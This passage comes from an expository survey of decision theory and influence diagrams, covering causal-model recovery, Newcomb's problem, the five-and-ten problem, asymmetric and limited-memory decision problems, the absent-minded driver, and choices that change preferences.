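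If the agent has zero regret, Richens and Everitt's method recovers the whole causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that affects utility, including variables the agent can't observe. The only exceptions occur with finely tuned probabilities, such as when a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. If the agent has a small positive regret δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the method may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

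The agent's policies for all the changes together contain the same information as a causal model, but a long list of the changes with the best policy for each would too. Richens and Everitt don't show that the agent stores this information in any particular form, so the word "learn" in the paper's title may suggest more than the theorem proves. They also don't recover counterfactuals about single cases.

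The theorem's premise is also demanding. They acknowledge that an agent that copes with only some interventions may have learned only part of the model. They expect the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, but they haven't proved it. Unlike Dawid's augmented diagrams, the theorem requires a well-defined intervention on every variable in the environment that affects utility, such as an intervention that turns an evening headache into a morning one.

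### Predicting choices in an unfamiliar setting

An observer often sees an agent in only one environment and wants to know how it would act in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much the observer can infer. They assume that the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility in some causal model of the world, and that it is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of each of its decisions in the observed environment.

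In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome Y, which it wants to maximise, is 0 or 1, and blood pressure Z may affect it. These are the results in the familiar environment:

| Share of patients | Z = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 0 | Z = 0, Y = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Suppose the AI must now treat people who also take a drug that fixes Z at 1. For the 40% of patients who would have had Z = 1 anyway, the AI knows what each treatment does. The familiar environment provides no evidence about how the other 60% would respond with Z = 1, so the AI could believe anything about their response. The share of patients it expects to have a good outcome could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80% with treatment 0, and from 40% to 100% with treatment 1. These ranges overlap, so the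 observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the table exactly. In one, 20% of outcomes with the drug are good under treatment 0 and 80% under treatment 1. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

For cases like this one, where the AI observes nothing before choosing, their theorem says that the observer can rule out decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

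P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) > P_{d*}(Z = z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_{d*}(Z = z).

In other words, the worst result the AI could expect from d must be better than the best it could expect from d*. This is more likely if the drug changes Z in few patients. Suppose that 90% of patients already had Z = 1, and that among them the outcome was good for 80% with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0. Treatment 1 would then lead to a good outcome for at least 72% of all patients, and treatment 0 for at most 46%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

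The condition is exact because, whenever it fails for a decision, some model consistent with the observed behaviour makes that decision at least as good as the alternatives. To predict more, the observer must either assume more about the agent's model or observe its behaviour in other environments. This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, because their observer learns a great deal from seeing how the agent chooses after a very wide range of interventions.

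### Several ways to retrain a system

The test for agency requires someone to change a mechanism in a way that the agent can learn about, but doesn't require anyone to force an action on the agent. Like a forced action, this change needs a definite meaning, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an experimenter must specify how to measure and set every mechanism. For the mouse, they suggest making the same change in every round, waiting until the mouse has stopped learning and then recording what it does. Measuring a mechanism exactly would take infinitely many rounds.

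The change is harder to specify for a system that somebody has to retrain. Suppose, as before, that a recommendation system shows political posts because readers click on 60% of them, compared with 50% of apolitical posts. Readers then lose interest in politics, and the click rate for political posts falls to 45%. If the designers train a new system from scratch, it will try both kinds of post and probably settle on apolitical ones. If they briefly continue training the old system, which hardly ever shows apolitical posts, it may never learn that apolitical posts now get more clicks. If they don't retrain it, its policy stays the same.

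Whether the system's policy would adapt therefore depends on the kind of retraining, just as the effect of a lower body weight depended on how people lost the weight. The answer determines whether the system counts as an agent and which arrows the diagram contains. Interventions on a person's policy raise the same problem, because banning aspirin, advising against it and charging more for it could each lead to a different pattern of use.

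The designers can deal with this as the health service dealt with its choice between slimming programmes. They can list the retraining procedures they might actually use, assign each one a value of a regime indicator, and estimate the distribution of policies each would produce.

The designers of a software system can copy it, retrain each copy differently from the same starting point and compare the results. They can't do this with its readers, so a claim about what the system would do if readers reacted differently still depends on what would change their reactions.

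## Choices that are predicted, or that the agent can predict

Designers who can copy a software system can run the copy first to find out what the original will choose. People who know each other well can often predict each other's choices too, though less reliably. An influence diagram contains no forecast of the decision-maker's choice, and solving it assumes that the tables for the other variables stay the same whichever policy she tries. Omitting the forecast and holding those tables fixed both become doubtful when somebody has acted on a forecast of her choice, or when she can forecast it herself.

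### Predicting a choice while making it

In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". One of Spohn's main reasons, quoted in Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, is that these probabilities play no role in the decision. In the aspirin problem, the sufferer compares a 0.60 chance of relief with a 0.40 chance. She gets the same answer whether she thinks she is 90% or 10% likely to take the tablets.

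In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) bases his argument on bets. Suppose somebody offers the sufferer a ticket that pays $1 if she takes aspirin. She already prefers to take aspirin, so she can make sure of winning, and the ticket is worth buying at any price up to $1. If her probability for an event is the price at which she would bet on it, her probability of taking aspirin must be 1. Levi also holds that a person can deliberate only about acts that she regards as serious possibilities, so going without aspirin would no longer be an option. The same argument removes every inferior option from every decision, which leaves a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

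Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that being ready to buy the ticket and take the aspirin is different from being ready to buy the ticket by itself. Someone who doubts that she will take the aspirin has reason not to pay the full dollar. Levi answers that such a doubt means she doesn't fully control the act, so she isn't deliberating about it.

Hájek's better reply is that betting prices are a poor measure of probability when the bet affects the event. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a bet that paid him a million dollars for doing so would keep him awake. He also denies that someone who is certain to choose rationally must already know what she will choose. She needs time to work out which option is best, and until she finishes, several options remain possible as far as she knows. An ideal reasoner who saw the answer at once would not need to deliberate.

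Another argument for the thesis, from Huw Price, is that a deliberating agent has no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek follows James Joyce, who argued in 2002 that her intentions give her such evidence, and that it is better than an onlooker's. Forbidding agents to assign probabilities to their own choices would also have odd consequences. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, he could not assign a probability to her worrying.

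These replies show that people can reasonably have probabilities for their own acts. Levi partly agrees, since he says that such probabilities are possible but useless for deliberation. Whether they are useless depends on the problem. Suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $100 in whichever of two closed boxes it expects the decision-maker to leave behind. She treats the location of the money as settled and wants the box that is more likely to contain it. If she thinks she is 80% likely to take the left box, the money is in the right one with probability

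0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794.

The right box looks better now, but the left one will look better if she comes to expect that she will take the right. Without some probability for her own act, she can't compare the boxes. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a series of such revisions. The agent raises her probability for the options that look better than average, recalculates, and repeats this until her probabilities stop changing. Here they stop when she gives each box probability 0.5. Spohn's argument fails for these boxes, though it is right about aspirin, where nobody has acted on a forecast of her choice.

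### Newcomb's problem in three diagrams

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that was right in 99% of earlier cases has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box. We can draw this problem in at least three ways, all of which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses.

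One diagram has a non-causal arrow from the choice to the prediction to show that the two usually match. The expected winnings are then 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking one box and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. This calculation conditions on the act, as *evidential decision theory* recommends. Taking one box has the higher expected winnings whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

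*Causal decision theory* leaves that arrow out. The predictor has already filled the box, so setting the choice from outside can't change the contents. If the player assigns probability p to the million being there, she expects $1,000,000p from taking one box and $1,000 more from taking both, whatever p is. Her value for p may depend on how she expects to choose. If she thinks she is 90% likely to take one box, p is 0.892, and she expects $892,000 from one box and $893,000 from both.

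In the remaining diagram, she chooses her policy, which is a mechanism variable. An arrow runs from the policy to the mechanism for the prediction, because the predictor responds to what kind of player she is. Setting the policy therefore changes both her act and the prediction.

| What the diagram assumes | Only the opaque box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act is evidence about the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
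| The prediction is independent of how the act is set | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| She sets the policy, and the predictor responds to it | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Dawid's distinction between an intended and an applied treatment shows where the diagrams disagree. Suppose that half of all players intend to take one box and half intend to take both, and that the predictor is right about 99% of each group. An experimenter then imposes a choice at the last moment, which the predictor could not foresee. The average winnings would be:

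| Intended choice | Experimenter imposes one box | Experimenter imposes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| All players | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Records of undisturbed players contain only the top left and middle right figures. Ignorability fails, as it did when people chose aspirin mainly for evening headaches. People who point out that one-boxers end up rich are comparing those two figures. *Newcomblike* problems are those in which an act is evidence about things it does not affect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) objects that causal decision theory prescribes low-scoring acts in many of these problems. Two-boxers reply that each player belongs to a single row, and that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in every row.

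In the aspirin example, the sufferer clearly needed the figures for imposed treatments. But a player in Newcomb's problem chooses for herself, and the predictor may have modelled the deliberation that leads to her choice. MacDermott and colleagues note that an experiment provides the figures that causal decision theory uses only if the predictor could not have foreseen which act the experimenter would assign. Dawid doesn't settle whether an ordinary choice resembles such an assignment, because he takes the idea of a free action as an undefined starting point.

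In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek centred the dispute on whether deciding is an intervention, as causal decision theorists think and evidential decision theorists deny. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes Glymour and Meek's conclusion that the two camps share their principles of choice but disagree about causes.

This explains why both sides can calculate correctly and still disagree, but it doesn't fit every two-boxer. Someone can accept that the predictor detected causes of her choice and still insist that the money is either in the box or not. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* finds three problems with Glymour and Meek's proposal, and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly the causal decision theories that David Lewis and Skyrms published in the early 1980s.

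Conditioning on the act and setting the policy give the same figures above, but they come apart if both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the player would take one box upon seeing it. Suppose she sees the million. Her act is no longer evidence about the contents, so conditioning recommends both boxes, for $1,001,000. Setting a policy means comparing averages over what she might see. The policy "take one box if the million is there, otherwise both" yields

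0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010,

while "always take both" yields $11,000. The first policy is better on average, but it requires her to leave $1,000 that she can see and could safely take.

Choosing a policy is not always a well-defined intervention either. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with identical source code. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If "changing the policy" means altering only this program's compiled copy, the opponent stays the same, and defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does. If it means altering how the source code compiles everywhere, the opponent changes too, and cooperating yields 2 instead of 1. They say that a causal model has to specify how to intervene on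 each variable, and the variable's name doesn't specify that here, as it didn't for body weight.

An analyst can solve any of these three diagrams by the usual methods, but those methods don't determine which one to draw. The 99% success rate doesn't either, because it is compatible with all three.

### Deciding before the predictor looks

Spohn defended taking both boxes for about thirty years, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) he argues that even a causal decision theorist should take only one. He begins with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and if he has it, he gets the money whether or not he later drinks. At noon he will have no reason to drink, so it seems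 he can't intend to.

Spohn adds a node for the decision itself, meaning the state of mind that leads to the act. If the man leaves the decision until noon, it comes after the scan, and he should not drink. But if he decides before midnight and refuses to reconsider, his decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink then gets him $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, which is worthwhile by ordinary causal reasoning.

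If we remove the decision node from this graph, the reading and the drinking remain correlated because the decision caused both. Spohn keeps the correlation by drawing an arrow from the drinking to the earlier reading. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it stands for the missing common cause, not for an effect backward in time. In Newcomb's problem, the player's decision similarly causes both her act and the prediction. If we remove the decision node, a shadow arrow runs from the act to the prediction, as in the diagram that evidential decision theorists use.

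Spohn doesn't accept every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Someone with the desire may as well smoke, because abstaining wouldn't remove the gene. If instead the desire itself caused cancer, a rational person would avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. Ellery Eells had drawn Newcomb's problem like the gene case, with a hidden cause of both the prediction and the decision. Once the player knows what she has decided, her act provides no further evidence about that hidden cause, so she should take both boxes.

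Spohn's graph requires the decision to come before the prediction, yet the player may first hear of the problem when standing in front of the boxes. He suggests that she was committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this when she reflects. He compares this to believing there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. This is the weak part of his account, as he concedes it may be, because a commitment that she discovers was already there when the predictor looked, so she can't bring it about now. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox* replies to Spohn and also reaches one-boxing, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

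The argument works much better if somebody can choose beforehand. A player who can commit herself before the predictor looks should commit to taking one box, because her choice then causes the prediction. The designers of a system that will later face a predictor are in the same position, since they choose its policy. An influence diagram of their problem has an ordinary decision node followed by an ordinary chance node. The dispute concerns only what the system should do once the contents of the boxes are fixed.

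### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own source code may be able to derive its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can go wrong in a trivial problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. In the code for its world, U is 10 if A is 10, and 5 if A is 5.

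The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $10 bill is worth more.

The culprit is the statement P, "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". In logic, a statement of the form "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. The argument then goes as follows:

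1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent will find the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
2. U is then 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can verify this reasoning from the code.
4. *Löb's theorem* says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
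5. So P is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof contains no mistake, and everything the agent has proved is true. The second half of P is true only because the agent never takes the $10, and it never takes the $10 because it has proved P. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because that is what lets the agent find the proof.

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, then P(A = 10) is zero, and the usual formula gives 0/0 for the probability of an outcome given that act. As with other null events, any value for this probability is consistent with the rest of the distribution. If the agent happens to assume that taking the $10 would yield nothing, it takes the $5 and never sees evidence to the contrary.

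An influence diagram avoids both versions of the problem. It has one decision node and a utility table with the entries 5 and 10, so the best choice is obvious. This works because whoever built the diagram supplied an outcome for each act, including the one that the agent won't perform. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has to derive those outcomes from a description of the world that includes the agent.

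### Repairs for agents that reason about themselves

A simple repair is to treat the probability of an outcome given each act as basic instead of calculating it as a ratio. Hájek prefers to treat all conditional probabilities this way, and Dawid's hypothetical distributions also don't require a probability for the act. This avoids dividing zero by zero, but it leaves open how an agent should get the right values for acts that it knows it won't perform.

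Demski and Garrabrant also consider changing the search. The agent could look for any proofs about what its acts lead to, starting with the shortest, and then take the better act. In the five-and-ten problem, it can prove directly from the world's code that taking $10 yields $10 and taking $5 yields $5. This proof is much shorter than a spurious proof that uses Löb's theorem, so the agent should find it first and take the $10. But in a complicated world, a spurious proof could be shorter than a proof of what an act really leads to, and the agent would then find the spurious one first.

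Another repair is to have the agent search for a proof that it won't take a particular bill before it compares the two. If it finds such a proof, it takes that bill immediately. If its proof system is reliable, it never finds one, because taking the bill would make the proved statement false. This search also blocks the spurious proof that taking the $10 yields $0, provided it covers long enough proofs. The world's code implies that taking the $10 yields $10, so a proof that it yields $0 would lead to a proof that the agent won't take the $10, which the earlier search would have found.

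For a contrary agent, deliberation does crowd out prediction, because the design prevents it from proving what it will do before it chooses. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that outside observers can't always predict what a free agent will do, even if they know everything about her and her situation and she doesn't randomise. An agent that defies every forecast it hears would be an example, provided it hears the forecast before it acts. A contrary rule is also risky, because if an error in the proof system let the agent "prove" that it would never take some disastrous action, it would take that action at once.

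Designers could instead make the agent choose at random now and then, so that no act has probability zero. An agent that took the $10 in one round out of a hundred would soon learn what taking it is worth. In Newcomb's problem, however, random acts show the effect of changing a single act, while an agent choosing a policy needs to know the effect of changing its usual choice. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes, and the predictor identifies its usual choice 99% of the time but can't foresee the random exceptions. When the agent takes one box at random, it gets $10,000 on average, compared with its usual $11,000. An agent that normally takes one box gets $990,000 on average, and $991,000 when it takes both at random. Each agent learns that taking both is better by $1,000. If the one-boxer then changes its policy, and the predictor notices, its average falls to $11,000. An agent that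 learns from random acts is in effect using the diagram in which the prediction is independent of how the act is set.

We can also use Pearl's kind of intervention, replacing the agent's output with a constant and leaving the rest of the world's code alone. In the five-and-ten problem, this gives the right answers of 5 and 10. But suppose the world contains Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and its code runs the agent's program twice, once to make the prediction and once to make the choice. Taking both boxes then earns more if we replace only the second output, but if we replace both outputs, taking one box earns $1,000,000 and taking both earns $1,000.

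*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) recommends the wider replacement. The theory intervenes on a logical fact, what the agent's decision function returns, whereas causal decision theory intervenes on a physical fact, what her body does. This is easy if the world's code calls the same program by name, but much harder if the predictor uses a different program that always gives the same answer, or one that agrees only 99% of the time. The agent also has to suppose that a program returns something it provably doesn't return, and work out what else would then be different. Demski and Garrabrant list this as a major open problem and note that most accounts of counterfactuals don't allow logically impossible suppositions.

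Spohn's later theory suggests a more modest repair. His decision-maker knows her own state of mind, but Spohn removes that certainty, and the probabilities for acts that follow from it, from the model that determines her act. An agent like this could know a great deal about itself and still treat both bills as open while choosing between them. Spohn still represents the link between decision and prediction with an arrow. A designer who knows about the predictor can draw that arrow in advance, but an agent that discovers a predictor by itself would need a rule for when to add one.

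## Decision problems that an influence diagram represents badly

Newcomb's problem is difficult because somebody has predicted the player's choice, but other problems are difficult because they don't fit the structure of an influence diagram, which has the same variables in every scenario, a separate policy for each decision, no loops and a fixed utility function. Sometimes a poor fit only makes the diagram larger or harder to solve, but sometimes the diagram omits something that affects which policy is best.

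### Options that exist only in some scenarios

In an *asymmetric* problem, earlier choices or events determine which variables occur, which values they can take or what the decision-maker will know. Bielza and colleagues give the example of an electricity company that can build a conventional reactor, an advanced one or neither. A conventional reactor succeeds with probability 0.98 and earns $8 billion; otherwise it loses $4 billion. An advanced reactor earns $12 billion with probability 0.66, loses $6 billion if it has a limited accident (probability 0.244) and loses $10 billion if it has a major one (probability 0.096).

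The company can first spend $1 billion to test the advanced reactor's components. The result can be bad, good or excellent, and the regulator will not license the advanced reactor after a bad result. The best policy is to run the test, then build the advanced reactor if the result is excellent and the conventional one otherwise. This policy has an expected profit of $8.13 billion, compared with $7.76 billion for building the conventional reactor without a test.

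A decision tree for this problem has 21 scenarios. An influence diagram must have a value for the test result even when nobody runs the test, so the analyst adds a dummy value, "no result". To rule out the advanced reactor after a bad result, the analyst gives that combination a large negative utility. The five variables then have 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations of values. The table for the test result has 24 entries, of which only eight are probabilities from the original problem and the other sixteen are zeros and ones.

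The enlarged diagram still yields the right policy and expected profit, so the dummy value is only an inconvenience here. It causes more trouble if the variable has arrows to other chance variables, because the analyst must then invent probabilities for those variables too. Bielza and colleagues avoid this in a diabetes diagnosis problem by separating the patient's blood glucose from the result of the blood test. The glucose level exists whether or not anyone measures it, so only the result needs a dummy value.

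Leaving out a dummy value can introduce a counterfactual. In the reactor diagram, the node for the conventional reactor's success has the same distribution whichever reactor the company builds. Taken literally, this assumes there is a fact about whether an unbuilt reactor would have failed. The assumption is harmless here, because the node affects utility only if the company builds a conventional reactor. Adding the value "not built" and an arrow from the building decision would remove the assumption but increase the number of combinations to 216. Dawid's regimes need similar dummy values, because every regime has a distribution over the same chance variables.

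### Putting trees inside the diagram

*Structuring Conditional Relationships in Influence Diagrams* (Smith, Holtzman and Matheson, 1993) reports that many analysts prefer decision trees for highly asymmetric problems. Trees need no dummy values. To avoid the usual drawbacks of trees, Smith, Holtzman and Matheson keep the influence diagram's graph and replace each table with a small tree. In the reactor problem, the tree for the building decision offers two options after a bad result and three in every other possible case, so the analyst no longer needs the hugely negative utility. The value "no result" remains, and more than one tree has to specify that skipping the test yields it, so the analyst has to keep the trees consistent.

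Bielza and Shenoy, in *A Comparison of Graphical Techniques for Asymmetric Decision Problems*, solved the reactor problem with ordinary decision trees, these distribution trees, *valuation networks* and *sequential decision diagrams*. Valuation networks store the restrictions on possible combinations in separate nodes. Sequential decision diagrams show each variable once, but their arrows follow the order of events and carry conditions such as "if the company skips the test". These diagrams need no dummy values, but they rely on a separate influence diagram for the probabilities, where the test result still has a dummy value.

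Bielza and Shenoy concluded that no method is best in every respect. For example, eliminating the node for the advanced reactor took 39 arithmetic operations with distribution trees and 80 with a valuation network, but valuation networks avoid repeating the restrictions. They tentatively recommended decision trees for small problems, distribution trees when the analyst already has a directed graph of the uncertain events, and sequential decision diagrams when the analyst doesn't have to reverse any probabilities and the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on one variable. *A New Method for tackling Asymmetric Decision Problems* (2015) describes a later alternative, the *chain event graph*, which starts from a tree of possible events and also represents independences.

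### Agents that forget

The usual assumption of no forgetting can make a diagram impossible to solve in practice. Lauritzen and Nilsson drop this assumption in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*. In their *limited-memory influence diagrams*, the arrows into a decision show everything the agent knows when she makes it, so she remembers an earlier observation only if an arrow runs from it to that decision.

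One example is a farmer who keeps pigs for four months and then sells them, at 1,000 Danish kroner for a healthy pig and 300 for a diseased one. In each of the first three months, a vet tests every pig and can give it a 100-kroner injection that makes disease less likely the next month. The test is positive for 80% of diseased pigs and 10% of healthy ones.

If the farmer keeps records, she has 32 possible histories of tests and injections to consider at the third decision. With monthly decisions for a year, she would have more than eight million at the twelfth. If she knows only the pig's age and its latest test result, she has two cases to consider each month. Her best policy without records is worth 727 kroner per pig, only slightly less than the 729 kroner it is worth with them.

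Limited-memory diagrams can also represent an agent that acts through separate parts. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a team with a common goal and limited communication as a single agent with imperfect recall, because one member may have to act without knowing what another has seen or done. It also mentions AI systems designed to forget, for instance to protect sensitive data. Limited-memory diagrams represent these cases accurately, but finding the best policy can be much harder.

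### Improving one policy at a time

A farmer with records can work out her best policy by starting with the last month and working backwards. This doesn't work without records, because how she should respond to a positive test in the third month depends on how likely the disease is, which depends on how she treats pigs in the second month. But the benefit of treating them in the second month depends on what she will do in the third.

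Because of this loop, she lacks sufficient recall, for which Lauritzen and Nilsson give a graphical test. An analyst can optimise a decision D before the others if D and the agent's observations at D d-separate the utilities downstream of D from all the other decisions and the agent's observations at those decisions. He then replaces D with a chance node that follows the optimal policy and looks for another decision that meets the same condition. If he can continue until no decisions remain, the resulting strategy is optimal.

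An analyst choosing a policy for one decision should start by assuming that the agent chooses at random at every other decision. If the analyst assumes deterministic policies instead, some situations may never arise, and a policy that looks optimal may do badly in them once the other policies change.

*Single policy updating* is still available if the test fails. It improves one policy while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until no single change helps. For the pigs, random injections are worth 644 kroner. Choosing the best policy for the third month raises this to 667, then for the second month to 690, and for the first month to 727. The farmer then injects no pigs in the first month and only those that test positive in later months. Because there are only 64 deterministic combinations of policies, Lauritzen and Nilsson could confirm that none was better.

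The method doesn't always end so well. In a game from Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, players in separate rooms each add a ball to an urn or remove one, and they score 1 if the urn is empty at the end. Removing a ball from an empty urn puts two balls in, and adding a ball to an urn with two has no effect. With two players and an empty urn at the start, the results are:

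| First player | Second player | Balls at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Add | 2 | 0 |
| Add | Add | 2 | 0 |
| Remove | Remove | 1 | 0 |
| Add | Remove | 0 | 1 |

If the players start with the policies in the top row, neither can raise the score alone, so single policy updating stops at 0. A random start would prevent this here. If the first player tosses a coin, the second does best to remove a ball, and then the first does best to add one.

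Bielza and colleagues describe a similar trap in the diabetes problem. The best plan may be to do a urine test and then a blood test if the first result is positive, even though neither test is worth its cost alone. An algorithm that updates one policy at a time can then stop at a plan with no tests.

Nobody is likely to find a fast method that always avoids such traps. Mauá and colleagues prove that deciding whether any combination of policies exceeds a given expected utility is NP-complete, even for simple graphs whose variables have at most three values. Still, their exact method solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables.

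An analyst can also solve an easier problem, in which the agent knows more, to find a limit on how much a policy could be improved. If the farmer knew each pig's true health, test result and treatment from the previous month, her problem would have sufficient recall, and her best policy would be worth 732 kroner. No policy without this information can do better, so her current policy, worth 727 kroner, is within 5 kroner of the best possible.

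### The absent-minded driver

An *absent-minded* agent can't remember whether she has already made a decision, unlike the farmer, who forgets what she did but knows which month it is. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, use the standard example from Piccione and Rubinstein, in which a driver's route has two exits that look alike. Her utility is 0 if she takes the first exit, 4 if she takes the second, and 1 if she takes neither. At either exit, she can't tell whether she has already passed the other.

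She must therefore follow the same policy at both. If she leaves with probability p at each exit she reaches, her expected payoff is

4(1 − p)p + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Always leaving yields 0 and never leaving yields 1, so every deterministic policy does worse. By contrast, *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that a single agent who forgets nothing can never do strictly better by randomising.

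An influence diagram with one decision node for each exit gives the wrong answer for the absent-minded driver, because it allows her to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, for a payoff of 4. A driver who knows which exit she has reached could do that, even if she had forgotten what she did at the previous one. The two drivers have different best policies, but their diagrams have the same graph and the same tables.

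Fox and colleagues add the missing information with a mechanism variable, a single policy node that points to both decisions. Each arrow stands for a separate random draw from that policy. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) instead treats the policy as the decision and what happens at each exit as a chance node, so the driver has one ordinary decision, the choice of p.

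These solutions are straightforward if she chooses p before setting out. Suppose she has planned on p = 1/3 and reconsiders at an exit. She always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so she might think there is a 60% chance that she is at the first. If she can change only her current choice, leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where the 2 is what her plan would earn on average at the second exit if she is now at the first. The two choices are worth the same, so she has no reason to change her plan.

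But if changing her mind now would also change what she does at the next exit, leaving with probability 2/3 appears to be worth 1.8. As in Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on whether she is choosing an act or a policy. Fox and colleagues follow Robert Aumann in assuming that she controls only her current act.

The driver has to randomise separately at each exit. Tossing a coin once, before the journey, to choose between always leaving and never leaving would earn her less than 1 on average. A forgetful agent with an opponent may need a single toss instead. In another of Fox and colleagues' examples, Bob plays matching pennies against Alice, but has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day. He can't remember what he submitted, and he loses if the two moves differ. If he randomises separately each time, Alice can hold him to winning a quarter of the games if she knows his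 policy. If he can look up the result of one coin toss on both occasions, he wins half. An analyst can represent the shared toss by adding a node for the coin, with arrows to both decisions.

### Quantities that affect each other

A diagram can't contain a loop because its joint distribution is the product of one table for each variable, and around a loop this product may not sum to 1. Suppose two yes-or-no variables each copy the other. The product is 1 for "both yes" and 1 for "both no", so the total is 2. If the first variable copies the second but the second does the opposite of the first, the product is 0 for every combination.

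Many loops disappear when the analyst adds time steps. For example, a pig's health affects its test result, the result affects whether the vet injects it, and the injection affects its health. Lauritzen and Nilsson draw a separate health node for each month, so this month's injection points to next month's health. Adding the steps loses no information, but it makes the diagram larger, and somebody has to estimate the probabilities for each step.

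Time steps are less practical for quantities that settle together faster than anyone measures them, like the pressure and volume of the gas in a cylinder. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that headache pain P and muscle tension T satisfy

P = 3 + 0.5T and T = 0.5P.

Suppose pain is P = 3 + T/2 and muscle tension is T = P/2, so they settle at P = 4 and T = 2. A tablet that reduces the 3 to 1.5 lowers pain to 2 and tension to 1, because the muscles relax as the pain eases, which reduces the pain further. An analyst who draws only the arrow from tension to pain would leave tension at 2 and predict a pain level of 2.5.

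He could instead combine pain and tension in one node and give it a distribution for each treatment. This is enough to decide whether the sufferer should take the tablet, if she cares only about where her pain settles. But he can't use it to predict that her pain would be 2.5 if she took the tablet with a treatment that holds tension at 2. That prediction requires either the separate equations or evidence about the two treatments together. The combined node also omits how long the pain takes to fall, which may be what she cares about most.

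### Choices that change what the agent wants

An influence diagram judges every outcome by the same utility function, but some choices change what a person wants. Suppose someone with chronic headaches can take mild tablets or start on strong ones, which she could stop after a month. She knows that the strong tablets would give her a craving for more:

| Plan | Utility by her values now | Utility by her values after a month on strong tablets |
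|---|---|---|
| Mild tablets | 5 | – |
| Strong tablets, then stop | 8 | 3 |
| Strong tablets, then continue | 2 | 6 |

If the diagram uses only her present values, the solution is to start the strong tablets and stop after a month, for a utility of 8. But after a month she would prefer to continue, which is worth only 2 by her present values. She should therefore take the mild tablets. The analyst can correct the diagram by treating her later self as a second agent with its own utility node, or by replacing the later decision with a chance node for what she will do.

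Neither correction helps someone who doesn't know which values she ought to use. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave the city for the country, and she would come to love whichever place she chose. The country is worth 9 by the values she would have after moving, and the city is worth 7 by the values she would have after staying. An analyst could add a node for her future values, draw one arrow to it from her decision and another from it to the utility node, and conclude that she should move.

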